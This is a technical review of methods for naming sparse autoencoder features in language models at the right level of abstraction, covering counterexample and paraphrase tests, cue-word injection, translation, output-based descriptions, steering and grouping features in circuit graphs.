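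Reports should give the spread of scores across repeated draws. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between lists of top features is less than twice what chance would give. When choosing between names for one feature, it is better to score every name on the same texts within each draw and compare the differences, because an unusually easy or hard set of texts then affects all the names.

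A measure of abstraction belongs beside each feature's score, and dominance is worth adding for any feature that an explanation relies on heavily. Entropy is the easiest measure to compute. If a feature fires on only one token, a conceptual name for it needs strong evidence other than its score, however high that score is. High entropy and a high score support a conceptual name better, but a feature that tracks spelling, such as one for words starting with S, could also have both.

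## Testing a conceptual name with counterexamples

When several names fit the same examples, a researcher can choose between them by writing new texts that fit only one.

### What each level predicts

Token injection keeps the words and removes the meaning, usually by inserting a feature's trigger words into unrelated text. A paraphrase test keeps the meaning and changes the words. Paraphrases tend to change the grammar as well, so a third test should keep the construction and swap the content words. Names at the three levels predict different results:

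| Test | Example | "The word 'wait'" | "An interjection that opens a sentence" | "Reconsidering a plan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words without the meaning | "Guests may wait in the lobby" | fires | silent | silent |
| Meaning without the words | "The bridge is out, so I'll take the tunnel after all" | silent | silent | fires |
| Construction with new content words | "Oh, that cake looks lovely" | silent | fires | silent |

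A combined name, "'wait' when the writer is reconsidering", predicts that the feature will not activate on any of the three texts, because none of them has both the word and the meaning.

The construction test can also refute a syntactic name. He et al. found that Neuronpedia had wrongly named one feature after third-person singular verbs. Short sentences such as "she bakes" and "it rains" share little except the verb form, so they make a name like that easy to check.

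One test is rarely enough to choose a feature's name. If a feature fires when "wait" is inserted into a text, the word alone can activate it, but the feature may also fire on changes of plan that never use the word.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues applied the first two tests to features that earlier methods would have named after reasoning. They took step-by-step answers from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, and compared them with ordinary web text. The texts were at most 64 tokens long. For each feature, the researchers recorded the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$:

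$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average activations, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the activations. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.8 would mean that a randomly chosen reasoning text activated the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary text 71 percent of the time. Feature activations don't follow a bell curve, so that percentage is only a rough guide.

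The 100 features with the largest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

The researchers then found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted them into 500 ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of doing this. Some added three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced existing words with them. Others inserted sequences of two or three tokens, in some cases with the words that usually come before them. The largest effect among the eight, again measured by Cohen's $d$, determined the feature's class. The last column is the average over the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset:

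| Class | Effect of the best injection | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | under 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues summarize their results by writing that a few inserted tokens activated 45 to 90 percent of the candidates. That range covers their 14 main configurations. Including the other eight, which use different models or ways of ranking features, widens it to 43 to 96 percent. These percentages include weakly token-driven features, for which the tokens explain only a small part of the activity. In two older Gemma models, at most 8 percent of candidates were in the strongest class.

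The measured effect of injection can depend heavily on the summary statistic. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, so injection closed 94 percent of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection closed only 36 percent of the gap between medians. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the averages.

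The test has two other weaknesses. Ma and colleagues compared the injected texts with unmodified ones, so part of the effect could come from disrupting the text. Inserting unrelated tokens in the same places would show how much. An inserted cue also carries meaning. When a passage begins "Wait, but", a good reader expects a correction, and a feature that represented this expectation would fire even if the correction never came. Sentences that use the cue word in another sense, like the one about guests in the lobby, avoid this problem.

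### Counterexamples for the remaining features

The context-dependent features needed a different test, so Ma and colleagues chose up to 20 of them per configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each feature's trigger words and strongest examples. Gemini wrote a hypothesis about what pattern the feature detected. In each round, it then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to produce five versions without the pattern.

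A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's highest level on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that level. The process stopped after three of each, or after ten rounds. In the main experiments, Gemini classified none of 248 features as genuine reasoning features and was highly confident about 236 of them.

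Many of the patterns it found were syntactic. Feature 163 in Gemma-3-4B fires on explanations of how the writer will tackle a question and on travel advice that begins "To reach the ancient temple ruins, tourists first need to traverse". The common pattern is a statement of purpose followed by "first", "then" and a verb such as "need" or "must".

Feature 1123 fires when a writer working out how many stickers Jane has left begins, "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers." It also fires on an account of someone stocking a break room with coffee, written with "first", "next" and adverbs such as "thoroughly". But it does not fire on a paraphrase of the sticker problem that includes "Jane starts with 7 and gives away 4".

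These examples refute the name "reasoning", but not every conceptual name. The paraphrase keeps the arithmetic but drops the writer's announcement of what to do next, while the break-room text keeps a sequence of planned steps. "Describing one's own steps in order" is a conceptual name that fits all three texts. Testing it would require passages that describe the writer's steps in order without the usual template, such as "Racks this morning, cables after lunch, and then I can go home."

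### Why sparsity may favor a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. Suppose each passage of reasoning contains a cue such as "wait", which the model represents by one direction at strength 1. The model represents the rest of the reasoning by a vector of the same length, but spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each, in a pattern that changes every time with the phrasing and the steps.

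With a penalty on total strength, the best solution subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets any strength below that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue's strength falls to 0.8, while most of the varied part disappears. Measured by squared length, the dictionary keeps 64 percent of the cue and about 1 percent of the rest. This differs from absorption, in which one feature represents part of what another should represent, because it happens even if the dictionary has every direction it needs. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

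The argument depends on the varied part having no direction in common across passages. If one direction for reconsidering were active in every such passage, the dictionary could keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The mathematics therefore explains why a dictionary might miss a concept that the model represents in many ways. It doesn't show that models represent reasoning that way, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

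### Are the criteria too strict?

Ma and colleagues call their definition of a reasoning feature "intentionally strict". The feature has to fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on typical reasoning phrases in other text, and keep firing when the reasoning is paraphrased. Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases, and three failures were enough to count against the feature. A feature that missed 10 percent of paraphrases would reach three failures within 50 attempts about 89 percent of the time.

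Most features failed much sooner. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 115 of these needed at most two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. A feature that failed on 10 percent of paraphrases would have a 7 percent chance of failing on three or more out of ten. However, Gemini wrote each text to exploit a suspected weakness, so these features may fail less often on ordinary text. Gemini also made the final classification. Running the procedure on a feature with a well-supported conceptual name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would test whether any feature can pass.

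Text length may also matter. A 64-token text can fit "First, I need to" but often not a mistake and its correction. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) notes a mismatch between features of single tokens and properties of a whole reasoning step, such as whether it is correct. This may be why Wang and colleagues could still detect most backtracking passages without cue words with a dictionary trained on longer chunks. Ma and colleagues' results cover single features selected by comparing two kinds of text. They acknowledge that a model could still represent reasoning across many features, or in features that respond to both a cue and its meaning.

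The closest thing to a reply comes from Lin and colleagues, who repeated the injection test on a reasoning model and replaced the pass-or-fail paraphrase test with a graded one. For each activating text, they measured the feature's activation on the original, on a paraphrase, on the same tokens in random order and on an unrelated text. The share of activation that the paraphrase retains is

$$R_{\text{para}} = \frac{z_{\text{para}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}},$$

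where each $z$ is an activation. The score is the median of this share minus the median share for the shuffled tokens. If a paraphrase typically retains 60 percent of the activation and shuffling retains 20 percent, the score is 0.4. A negative score means that the words matter more than what they express.

Lin and colleagues compared both tests with a measure they call nonlocality. They calculate how much a tiny change to each earlier token's vector would alter the feature's activation, then take the entropy of these influences. With 128 tokens, nonlocality ranges from 0 bits, when one token has all the influence, to 7 bits, when all tokens have equal influence. A feature for the name "Robert" scored near the low end, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0.

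When the researchers compared a random context-dependent feature with a random token-driven one, the context-dependent feature had higher nonlocality 73 to 84 percent of the time. Nonlocality was much more weakly related to the paraphrase score, with a correlation of 0.27. It measures how much context a feature uses, not how abstract the feature is. A feature that tracks whether a bracket is still open may depend on a distant token without representing any concept. But nonlocality can help distinguish features with similar names. Lin and colleagues point out that two features could both have names about beauty, although one fires on the word and the other on descriptions of beautiful scenes.

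They also found a confound that none of the three tests would catch. Other researchers had selected 25 features for responding differently to harmful requests and disguised versions of the same requests. Twenty-one of these features fired almost exclusively on the first token of the undisguised request, so they apparently tracked position rather than harm. Putting a harmless sentence in front of the request is a simple way to check for this.

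Researchers still label features as reasoning features. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) calls one feature a "reasoning monitor" and reports that suppressing the leading reasoning features also disrupted mathematical typesetting and removed nearly all boxed final answers. The paper concludes that the same features encode both reasoning and format. But suppressing features that tracked only the format of worked solutions could produce the same result.

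### Near misses from similar sentences

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) checks whether a name is too broad by looking for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

Suppose a feature fires on "The vet weighed the spaniel" and has the draft name "dogs". We would expect it to stay silent on a random sentence about tax law under almost any name, so that test reveals little. "The spaniel slept by the fire" is a better test, because silence there would count against "dogs" and suggest something narrower, such as veterinary care. "The vet weighed the tortoise" would then test whether the feature fires without a dog.

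The paper combines these near misses with two changes to the explainer, which gives each name separate components and repeatedly revises it in a branching tree of alternatives. Both changes improved the names. The near misses also exposed biases in existing methods, which fits the earlier finding that broad names score much lower when the test includes such texts.

Similar sentences mostly test a name's breadth. They help test its level of abstraction only if they resemble the activating text in one respect and differ in another. For example, "The vet weighed the poodle" has a similar meaning but omits "spaniel", while "The spaniel breeder sued the council" keeps the word but changes the subject. A search for similar sentences may find neither kind, in which case someone has to write them.

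### Names that survive translation

Translation is a demanding paraphrase test because it can change every word, the grammar and the alphabet. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature passes this test, and more recent work has measured how often other features do.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting a sentence from one script to the other changes nothing but the characters. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases and recorded which features were active on the last token in Gemma-3-27B. The overlap between two sets of active features, $F$ and $F'$, is

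$$J = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}.$$

An English sentence and a paraphrase of it in Russian had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text activates 14 features, the paraphrases share about eight features and the unrelated sentences about three. The overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57. Because the English and Russian texts differ in script, language and wording, the additional overlap is good evidence that some features track meaning.

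Karne then looked at individual features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and had conceptual names on Neuronpedia. The table gives the share of cases in which they failed to fire on another version of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
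| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The conceptual names were accurate most of the time. Even in the worst case, the features fired on about 65 percent of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences. But a layer-53 feature named "political leaders" fired on a sentence in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian and not in Serbian Cyrillic. The meaning was identical, so the name should mention which languages it was tested in. Karne suggests that features work less well on forms of text that were rarer in the model's training data. Alternatively, a more general feature may fire instead, in which case the model may not have lost the meaning.

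The English and Russian figures make the features look somewhat better than they are, because Karne had selected features that already fired on a version of the sentence in each language. The figures are still useful for judging how strict the reasoning study is. If features with apparently good conceptual names fail to fire on 7 to 15 percent of English paraphrases, a few failures in 50 attempts shouldn't be enough to reject one.

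A miss rate also can't show that a feature is specific to its concept, since a feature that was active on everything would never miss. *LangFIR* (2026) describes features in Llama 3.1 8B that are active across languages without tracking a concept. One is active 88 percent of the time, and another responds to headings and punctuation. A cross-language test therefore needs unrelated sentences in each language as well as translations.

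Other studies report less sharing across scripts and languages, mainly because they count different features. According to Karne, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of language-associated features. Karne found an overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts, but that figure includes all active features, and both scripts are in everyday use. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found only 503 language-shared features among about 2 million. Its method is designed to find features associated with particular languages, so 503 is not an estimate of how many concepts are shared across languages. The features shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, which roughly agrees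 with Karne.

### Separate tests for the word and its context

A name such as "'the' in mathematical text" needs a separate test for each part. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows why, using a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, where amino acids take the place of words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and a typical feature name is "fires on zinc-coordination residues". This name specifies both the kind of residue (mostly histidine or cysteine) and its context (a site that binds zinc).

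For 17 features whose activating examples had a recognizable pattern, the researchers checked the claims about residues and context against databases of known proteins. All the residue claims held, as did 11 of the 16 context claims they could test.

The choice of comparison was important. Histidine often binds zinc, so a feature that fired on every histidine would seem to favor zinc sites if the researchers compared it with all residues. They compared it with other histidines instead:

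$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of activating histidines at zinc sites}}{\text{share of all histidines at zinc sites}}$$

A plain histidine detector would score 1 on this kind of comparison, while four zinc features scored between 6 and 13, which supports including zinc in their names. The equivalent test for text compares the occurrences of "the" that activate a feature with other occurrences of "the", rather than with random words.

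The claims about context held more often for features that responded to few occurrences of their preferred residue. Ten features fired on at most 18 percent of those occurrences, and the claimed context was right for nine. Seven others also responded weakly to many other occurrences, and the claimed context was right for only two of the six that the researchers could test. A feature that responds to few occurrences of its preferred word or residue is thus a good candidate for a name that includes a context, while one that responds to nearly all of them probably needs only the word or residue.

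The study also shows how a judge can overlook context. A language model asked to find the odd one out among five protein fragments succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a simple rule that used only the highlighted residues. When the odd fragment had the same main residue as the others, the model's accuracy fell to 15 percent, no better than guessing.

The sample is small and comes from one layer of one model. The describer had also seen some database annotations, but excluding the proteins it had seen didn't change any verdict. The researchers note that a failed test doesn't always refute a name, so some of the five failures may reflect a lack of data.

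### A protocol for one feature

Suppose a feature fires on "Wait, that can't be right", and the candidates are the three names in the first table and the combined name. A researcher could choose between them as follows:

1. Write down what each name predicts and decide what counts as firing, for example a quarter of the median activation on the original examples.
2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the activations to write varied texts for each of the three tests, and ask a second person to check the meaning. Karne's native speakers accepted 96 percent of the English paraphrases unchanged but only 71 percent of the Serbian ones, so this check matters most for translations.
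3. Run the texts in random order and keep a running score for each test. Start at 1, multiply by 1.7 whenever the feature does what the conceptual name predicts, and multiply by 0.3 whenever it doesn't.
4. Stop a test when its score rises above 20 or falls below 0.05, or after 40 texts.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result if the conceptual name predicts correctly 85 percent of the time, divided by its probability if the name is right only half the time ($0.85/0.5 = 1.7$ for a correct prediction and $0.15/0.5 = 0.3$ for a wrong one). If the name is right no more than half the time, the chance of the score ever passing 20 is at most 5 percent, however often the researcher checks the results. Without such a rule, stopping as soon as the results look good would make false successes much more common. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*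 uses the same kind of guarantee for tests that remove features from a model. The guarantee assumes that the texts are independent, so ten versions of one sentence shouldn't count as ten texts.

These are invented results for the feature:

| Test | As the conceptual name predicts | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" without reconsidering | silent on 6 of 6 | 24 | passes |
| Other opening interjections | silent on 8 of 9 | 21 | passes |
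| Reconsidering without "wait" | fires on 1 of 4 | 0.046 | fails |

Before concluding that the name failed, the researcher should examine the three misses. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) explains that in dictionaries that keep only the strongest features, a small change in a feature's score can push it out of the active set. If the feature narrowly missed the cutoff on the paraphrases, its inactivity is weak evidence against the name. A narrower feature may also have absorbed these cases.

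If neither explanation applies, the researcher should use the lowest-level name that fits all the results. "The word 'wait'" fails because the feature did not fire on the word in six unrelated texts, and the syntactic name fails because the feature did not fire on most other interjections. The combined name, "'wait' when the writer is reconsidering", fits. If the feature had fired on the six unrelated texts but not on the paraphrases, "the word 'wait'" would have been enough.

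A conceptual name that passes all three tests needs one more check, because a feature that only detects a list of cue words could pass them too. If the successful paraphrases contain "after all" or "on second thought", the researcher should put those phrases into unrelated texts and write new paraphrases without them. If a test is still inconclusive after 40 texts, the lower-level name is safer.

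## Naming a feature by what it does

The counterexamples so far all test when a feature fires. But a feature also affects the model's later layers and output, and the right name for that effect may be at a different level of abstraction from the right name for its trigger. For example, a feature that fires only on the word "sommelier" has a lexical trigger, but its effect could be conceptual, making "wine", "vintage" and "cellar" all more likely to follow. Conversely, a feature could fire in many unrelated contexts but always promote the word "during".

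The text that activates a feature can also differ in subject from the words the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. The two subjects together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the activating texts would probably name the feature "business competition" and might be surprised when steering with it made the model write about war.

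### Reading the promoted tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of naming features by their effects. The cheaper one, VocabProj, compares a feature's direction with the model's output weights:

$$w_i = W_U\, N(d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $N$ is the model's final normalization step, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns an activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores in $w_i$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. An explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a name. Computing the scores requires one matrix multiplication and no corpus. The method doesn't account for what later layers do with the feature, and its names describe a feature's effects less well in early layers.

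The other method, TokenChange, measures the effect by running the model. The researchers hold the feature at a high strength while the model reads 32 random excerpts, then average the change in each token's score.

They compared these names with ordinary ones based on activating examples, using 9,600 sparse autoencoder features and 2,560 neurons from four models. There were two tests:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the name and five that didn't. A name passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average.
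- For the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A name passed if a judge could use it to pick out the right feature's texts. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Names based on activating examples did better on the input test, and names based on outputs did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score, so a high detection score is a poor predictor of what steering will do.

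The output test is little help in judging a name's level of abstraction. The competing texts come from random features, so "the word 'war'" and "armed conflict" would both pass.

To see how often the two kinds of name disagree, the researchers compared them by hand for 100 Gemma features:

| Relation between the two names | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
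| Output name more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature in the second group had an input name about political events and an output name about days, weeks and months. Together, the names suggest that the feature helps the model give the date of an event.

The comparison probably understates disagreement, since it covered only names that had passed the input and output tests. The third group may also partly reflect the format, because an explainer that sees a list of words without sentences has little information beyond their common topic and will tend to choose a general, conceptual name. "More general" can mean either a broader name or one at a different level.

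The tokens a feature promotes can help find what triggers it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired on Neuronpedia's texts and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 percent of the features trained on the model's main activation vector, but only 9 percent of those trained on the output of its MLP layers, which process each token separately. A single token after the start-of-text marker activated 73 percent of the features that fired. This suggests that those features respond to particular tokens, although a lone token is an unusual input.

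### Names from weights alone

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without any text or explainer. They use the same calculation for promoted tokens and add one for triggers:

$$u_i = W_E\, e_i$$

Here $e_i$ contains the feature's encoder weights, and $W_E$ contains the embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent each token. A token with a high score in $u_i$ should help activate the feature.

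A feature counts as "semantic" in this study if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. For promoted tokens, the cutoff for each condition is the median in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. At most half of the features in that layer can therefore pass in any model, so the way the share of semantic features varies across layers is more informative than the overall share.

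In two Gemma models, 24 and 26 percent of features passed on average, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features passed for promoted tokens, but more than half did in the final layer. For trigger tokens, the share that passed was high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. Gemma uses the same matrix for reading and writing tokens, which makes triggers and effects harder to distinguish by looking at the weights. Llama has separate matrices, so an early feature can have an obvious lexical trigger and no clear set of promoted tokens.

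"Semantic" is a misleading term for these features because similar spelling is one of the test's conditions. One feature that passed promotes "Ex", "exh", "EXC" and "eks", which share letters and sounds but no meaning. A transit feature that promoted "train", "ferry" and "bridge" would probably fail. Some features that passed do cover more than one spelling, such as one that promotes "your" and its equivalents in Korean and Thai. But the test favors lexical effects, so it shouldn't be used to count conceptual features.

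To check the predicted effects, Liu and Deng removed 100 passing features per layer, each on the text that activated it most strongly. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing the passing feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the comparison feature did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for passing features and 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features. The weights evidently predict real effects on individual tokens. Testing whether the effect extends to a whole topic would require measuring related words with different spellings.

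Some features mainly change where the next layer's attention goes, an effect that doesn't appear in any list of promoted tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Liu and Deng confirmed this effect by removing these features as well. The median change in attention was at least 43 times as large as for comparison features when the features affected which earlier tokens a token attends to, and at least 9 times as large when they made a token attract attention. A feature that fires on commas and makes later tokens attend to them could correctly be named "commas", but that name would leave out its function.

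### Why steering can mislead

Steering tests an effect directly, and the fourth measure in Puri and colleagues' FADE framework, faithfulness, turns the result into a score. The researchers have the model continue random texts while they set the feature to different multiples of its highest natural activation. A language model then judges which continuations express the named concept. If $R$ lists the share of such continuations at each setting and $R_0$ is the share with the feature at zero, the score is

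$$F = \frac{\max\big(\max(R) - R_0,\; 0\big)}{1 - R_0}.$$

Suppose the concept appears in 5 percent of continuations with the feature at zero, and in 12, 62 and 31 percent at three increasing strengths. Then $F = (0.62 - 0.05)/(1 - 0.05) = 0.60$, or 60 percent of the largest possible increase. The score uses only the best setting, so it doesn't reflect the drop from 62 to 31 percent at the highest strength, perhaps because the text became incoherent.

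Lin and colleagues pointed out an ambiguity in features that make a model backtrack, and even a high score can't resolve it. If the feature in this example makes the model write "Wait", and a change of plan follows every time, the names "the word 'wait'" and "reconsidering a plan" both score 0.60. The lexical name predicts the extra "Wait", and writing that word may be what leads to the change of plan.

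Three variations on the experiment would help separate the names:

- Prevent the model from choosing "wait" and its variants. If it still changes its plans more often, the feature's effect goes beyond the word.
- Insert "Wait" by hand without steering. If this produces just as many corrections, the steering result gives no reason to prefer the conceptual name.
- Steer while the model writes instructions for hotel guests. "Please wait in the lobby" would support the lexical name.

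Steering also puts a feature in unusual conditions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold it at a high value on every token, although it might normally fire on one token in a thousand. Liu and Deng avoid this by removing the feature from texts on which it fires naturally. But a weak effect under either method doesn't refute a name that describes what triggers the feature, because a feature can reliably detect French without making the model write in French.

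### Groups in circuit graphs

Researchers who trace how a model reaches an answer need to name features by their effects as well as their triggers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build attribution graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers. They name some features for the tokens that activate them and others, such as "say DAG", for the tokens they promote. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, and naming them also requires looking at what they connect to.

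Even a simplified graph can have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. One of their prompts asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers group them because all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with D, though the features may represent other things in a text about cameras or music.

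In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such groups to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their graph, "Dallas" feeds into "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed into "say Austin". They fixed the names and groups before running any interventions. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

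The prompt never mentions Texas, so the Texas features can't simply be detecting that word in the input. This supports a conceptual name better than the swap alone, which would also succeed if the features only prepared the model to write "Texas" or "Austin". Asking the same question in another language, or asking about the Lone Star State, would test the name further. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as "very rough interpretations" and their diagrams as subjective simplifications.

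### Automating the grouping

Grouping by hand can take an hour or two per graph, and the automatic methods differ in how they define a similar role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, calculate how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. If $a$ is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and $c$ is the similarity of their effects, their overall similarity on a prompt is

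$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c}.$$

Two neurons with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$ score only 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two values is 0.5. So neurons with the same trigger but different effects tend to end up in separate groups.

The method also produces separate descriptions of each group's inputs and effects. For groups that people had chosen on the Dallas question, an expert and a language model described inputs about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 between predicted and true contributions. The language model described effects better than the expert, with 0.81 against 0.65, though it had 20 attempts at each description and Arora and colleagues kept the best. The gap suggests that people find effects harder to summarize by reading examples.

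Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test features on a few new prompts with similar grammar and different content. One feature fires weakly on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt but not on "is" in "A state in the United States is Texas", so it doesn't simply detect that word. It fires most strongly on "the" just before "capital city", so they named it "Say (capital)".

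Its other activations suggest a more conceptual name. The feature also fires just before "Austin" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and just before "seat of government", a phrase that describes a capital. "About to mention a capital city" fits these cases better than "about to write the word 'capital'", though five extra prompts are too few to be sure. The method can't make this distinction because it names every group after a single token.

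Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by weakening one state's features and strengthening another's. This changed the answer to the second state's capital in 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 percent for random features in the same layers. Both figures use the best combination of groups and the best strength found for each pair, so 72.8 percent is more than a single fixed intervention would achieve. Success varied by subject, from 78 percent for book authors to 19 percent for painters' first names. Texas was the only state with a human-labeled graph, and swaps to it succeeded from 40 of the 49 other states with automatic groups and 38 with human ones. The groups clearly affect the answer, but any set of features that promotes the right capital could pass this test, however specific or abstract its name is.

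### When grouping restores a concept and when it imposes one

Grouping features can repair the effects of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that fired on all of them, but found only features that fired on some. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. If these features all promote "during", grouping them as "say 'during'" recovers an effect that the dictionary had split among them. This name is lexical, even though the contexts that trigger the features may need syntactic or conceptual names.

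The "Digital" group depends more on its prompt. Its features all help to produce a D, but their differences could matter in a sentence that isn't about an acronym. A group can also include features that barely fit its name. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" group has one that fires more strongly on "synergy". Including that feature is reasonable when explaining that one answer, but calling it "Michael Jordan" elsewhere would be a mistake.

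When a language model groups the features, its instructions can determine the level of abstraction. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini group features by their descriptions. It found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. However, the instructions initially forbid groups for grammatical patterns, and a later step dissolves most of those that form anyway. The researchers also instructed the model to avoid terms such as "syntactic" when describing features.

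This suits questions about capitals, but three of the 15 prompts used to compare the method with human grouping depend on grammar. One is "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are" because "keys" is plural. Features for a plural subject could be central to that answer, but the instructions make them easy to discard. The instructions include exceptions for patterns central to the prompt, but the language model has to identify when one applies.

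The names for arithmetic groups had a different problem. Of 1,885 groups for about 200 addition prompts, only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to particular digits or the plus sign, and many of the rest to numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues had found more specific features in Claude, such as ones for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Gemma, the model in this study, may add differently, but names such as "digit tokens" would not show how it adds. Even so, a judge could pick out which of ten features belonged to a group 87 percent of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent rather than whether it reveals meaningful structure.

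A researcher should therefore test a group on new prompts before treating it as a concept in the model. If the group is more than a convenient grouping, its members should together cover the new cases and keep having similar effects. Removing them one at a time would show whether a few features produce the whole effect. Random groups of the same size from the same layers provide a baseline. A group that works only on the original prompt can keep its label there, but the label describes a role in one computation and shouldn't replace the names of the individual features.

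### Matching the name to its use

A feature's intended use determines which evidence its name should rest on. For the feature that links business competition with war, the names might be:

| Use | Name based on | Suitable name |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | inputs | competition in business and finance |
| Steering | outputs | words about war |
| Explaining a computation | both | describing business competition as war |

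If a feature will be used for detection, its name has to predict when it fires, so the tests on paraphrases and inserted words matter most. A deception alarm needs those tests even if steering with the feature makes the model write deceptive text. If the feature will be used for steering, its name should describe what changes in the output, including any cue word that could explain the other changes, and give the steering strengths at which the effect appears. If the effect has been tested only on "wait", the name should be "promotes 'wait'".

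An explanation needs both what the feature fires on and what it promotes, because it describes how one step leads to the next. Recording the two separately is clearest, as in "fires on competition in business; promotes words about war", since each part can then have its own level of abstraction and its own evidence. A single phrase that combines them is a further hypothesis. Here, it predicts that the feature contributes to "war" in "the two airlines are in a price war", which a researcher can check by removing the feature just before that word.

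## Whether models contain natural concepts

Some levels of abstraction might fit a model better than others, regardless of how the feature names will be used. If every good model of text learns a concept of reconsidering a plan, a researcher who names a feature after that concept can be right or wrong. If good models don't all learn it, the name is one of several convenient descriptions. In either case, it makes sense to choose a name that suits its use.

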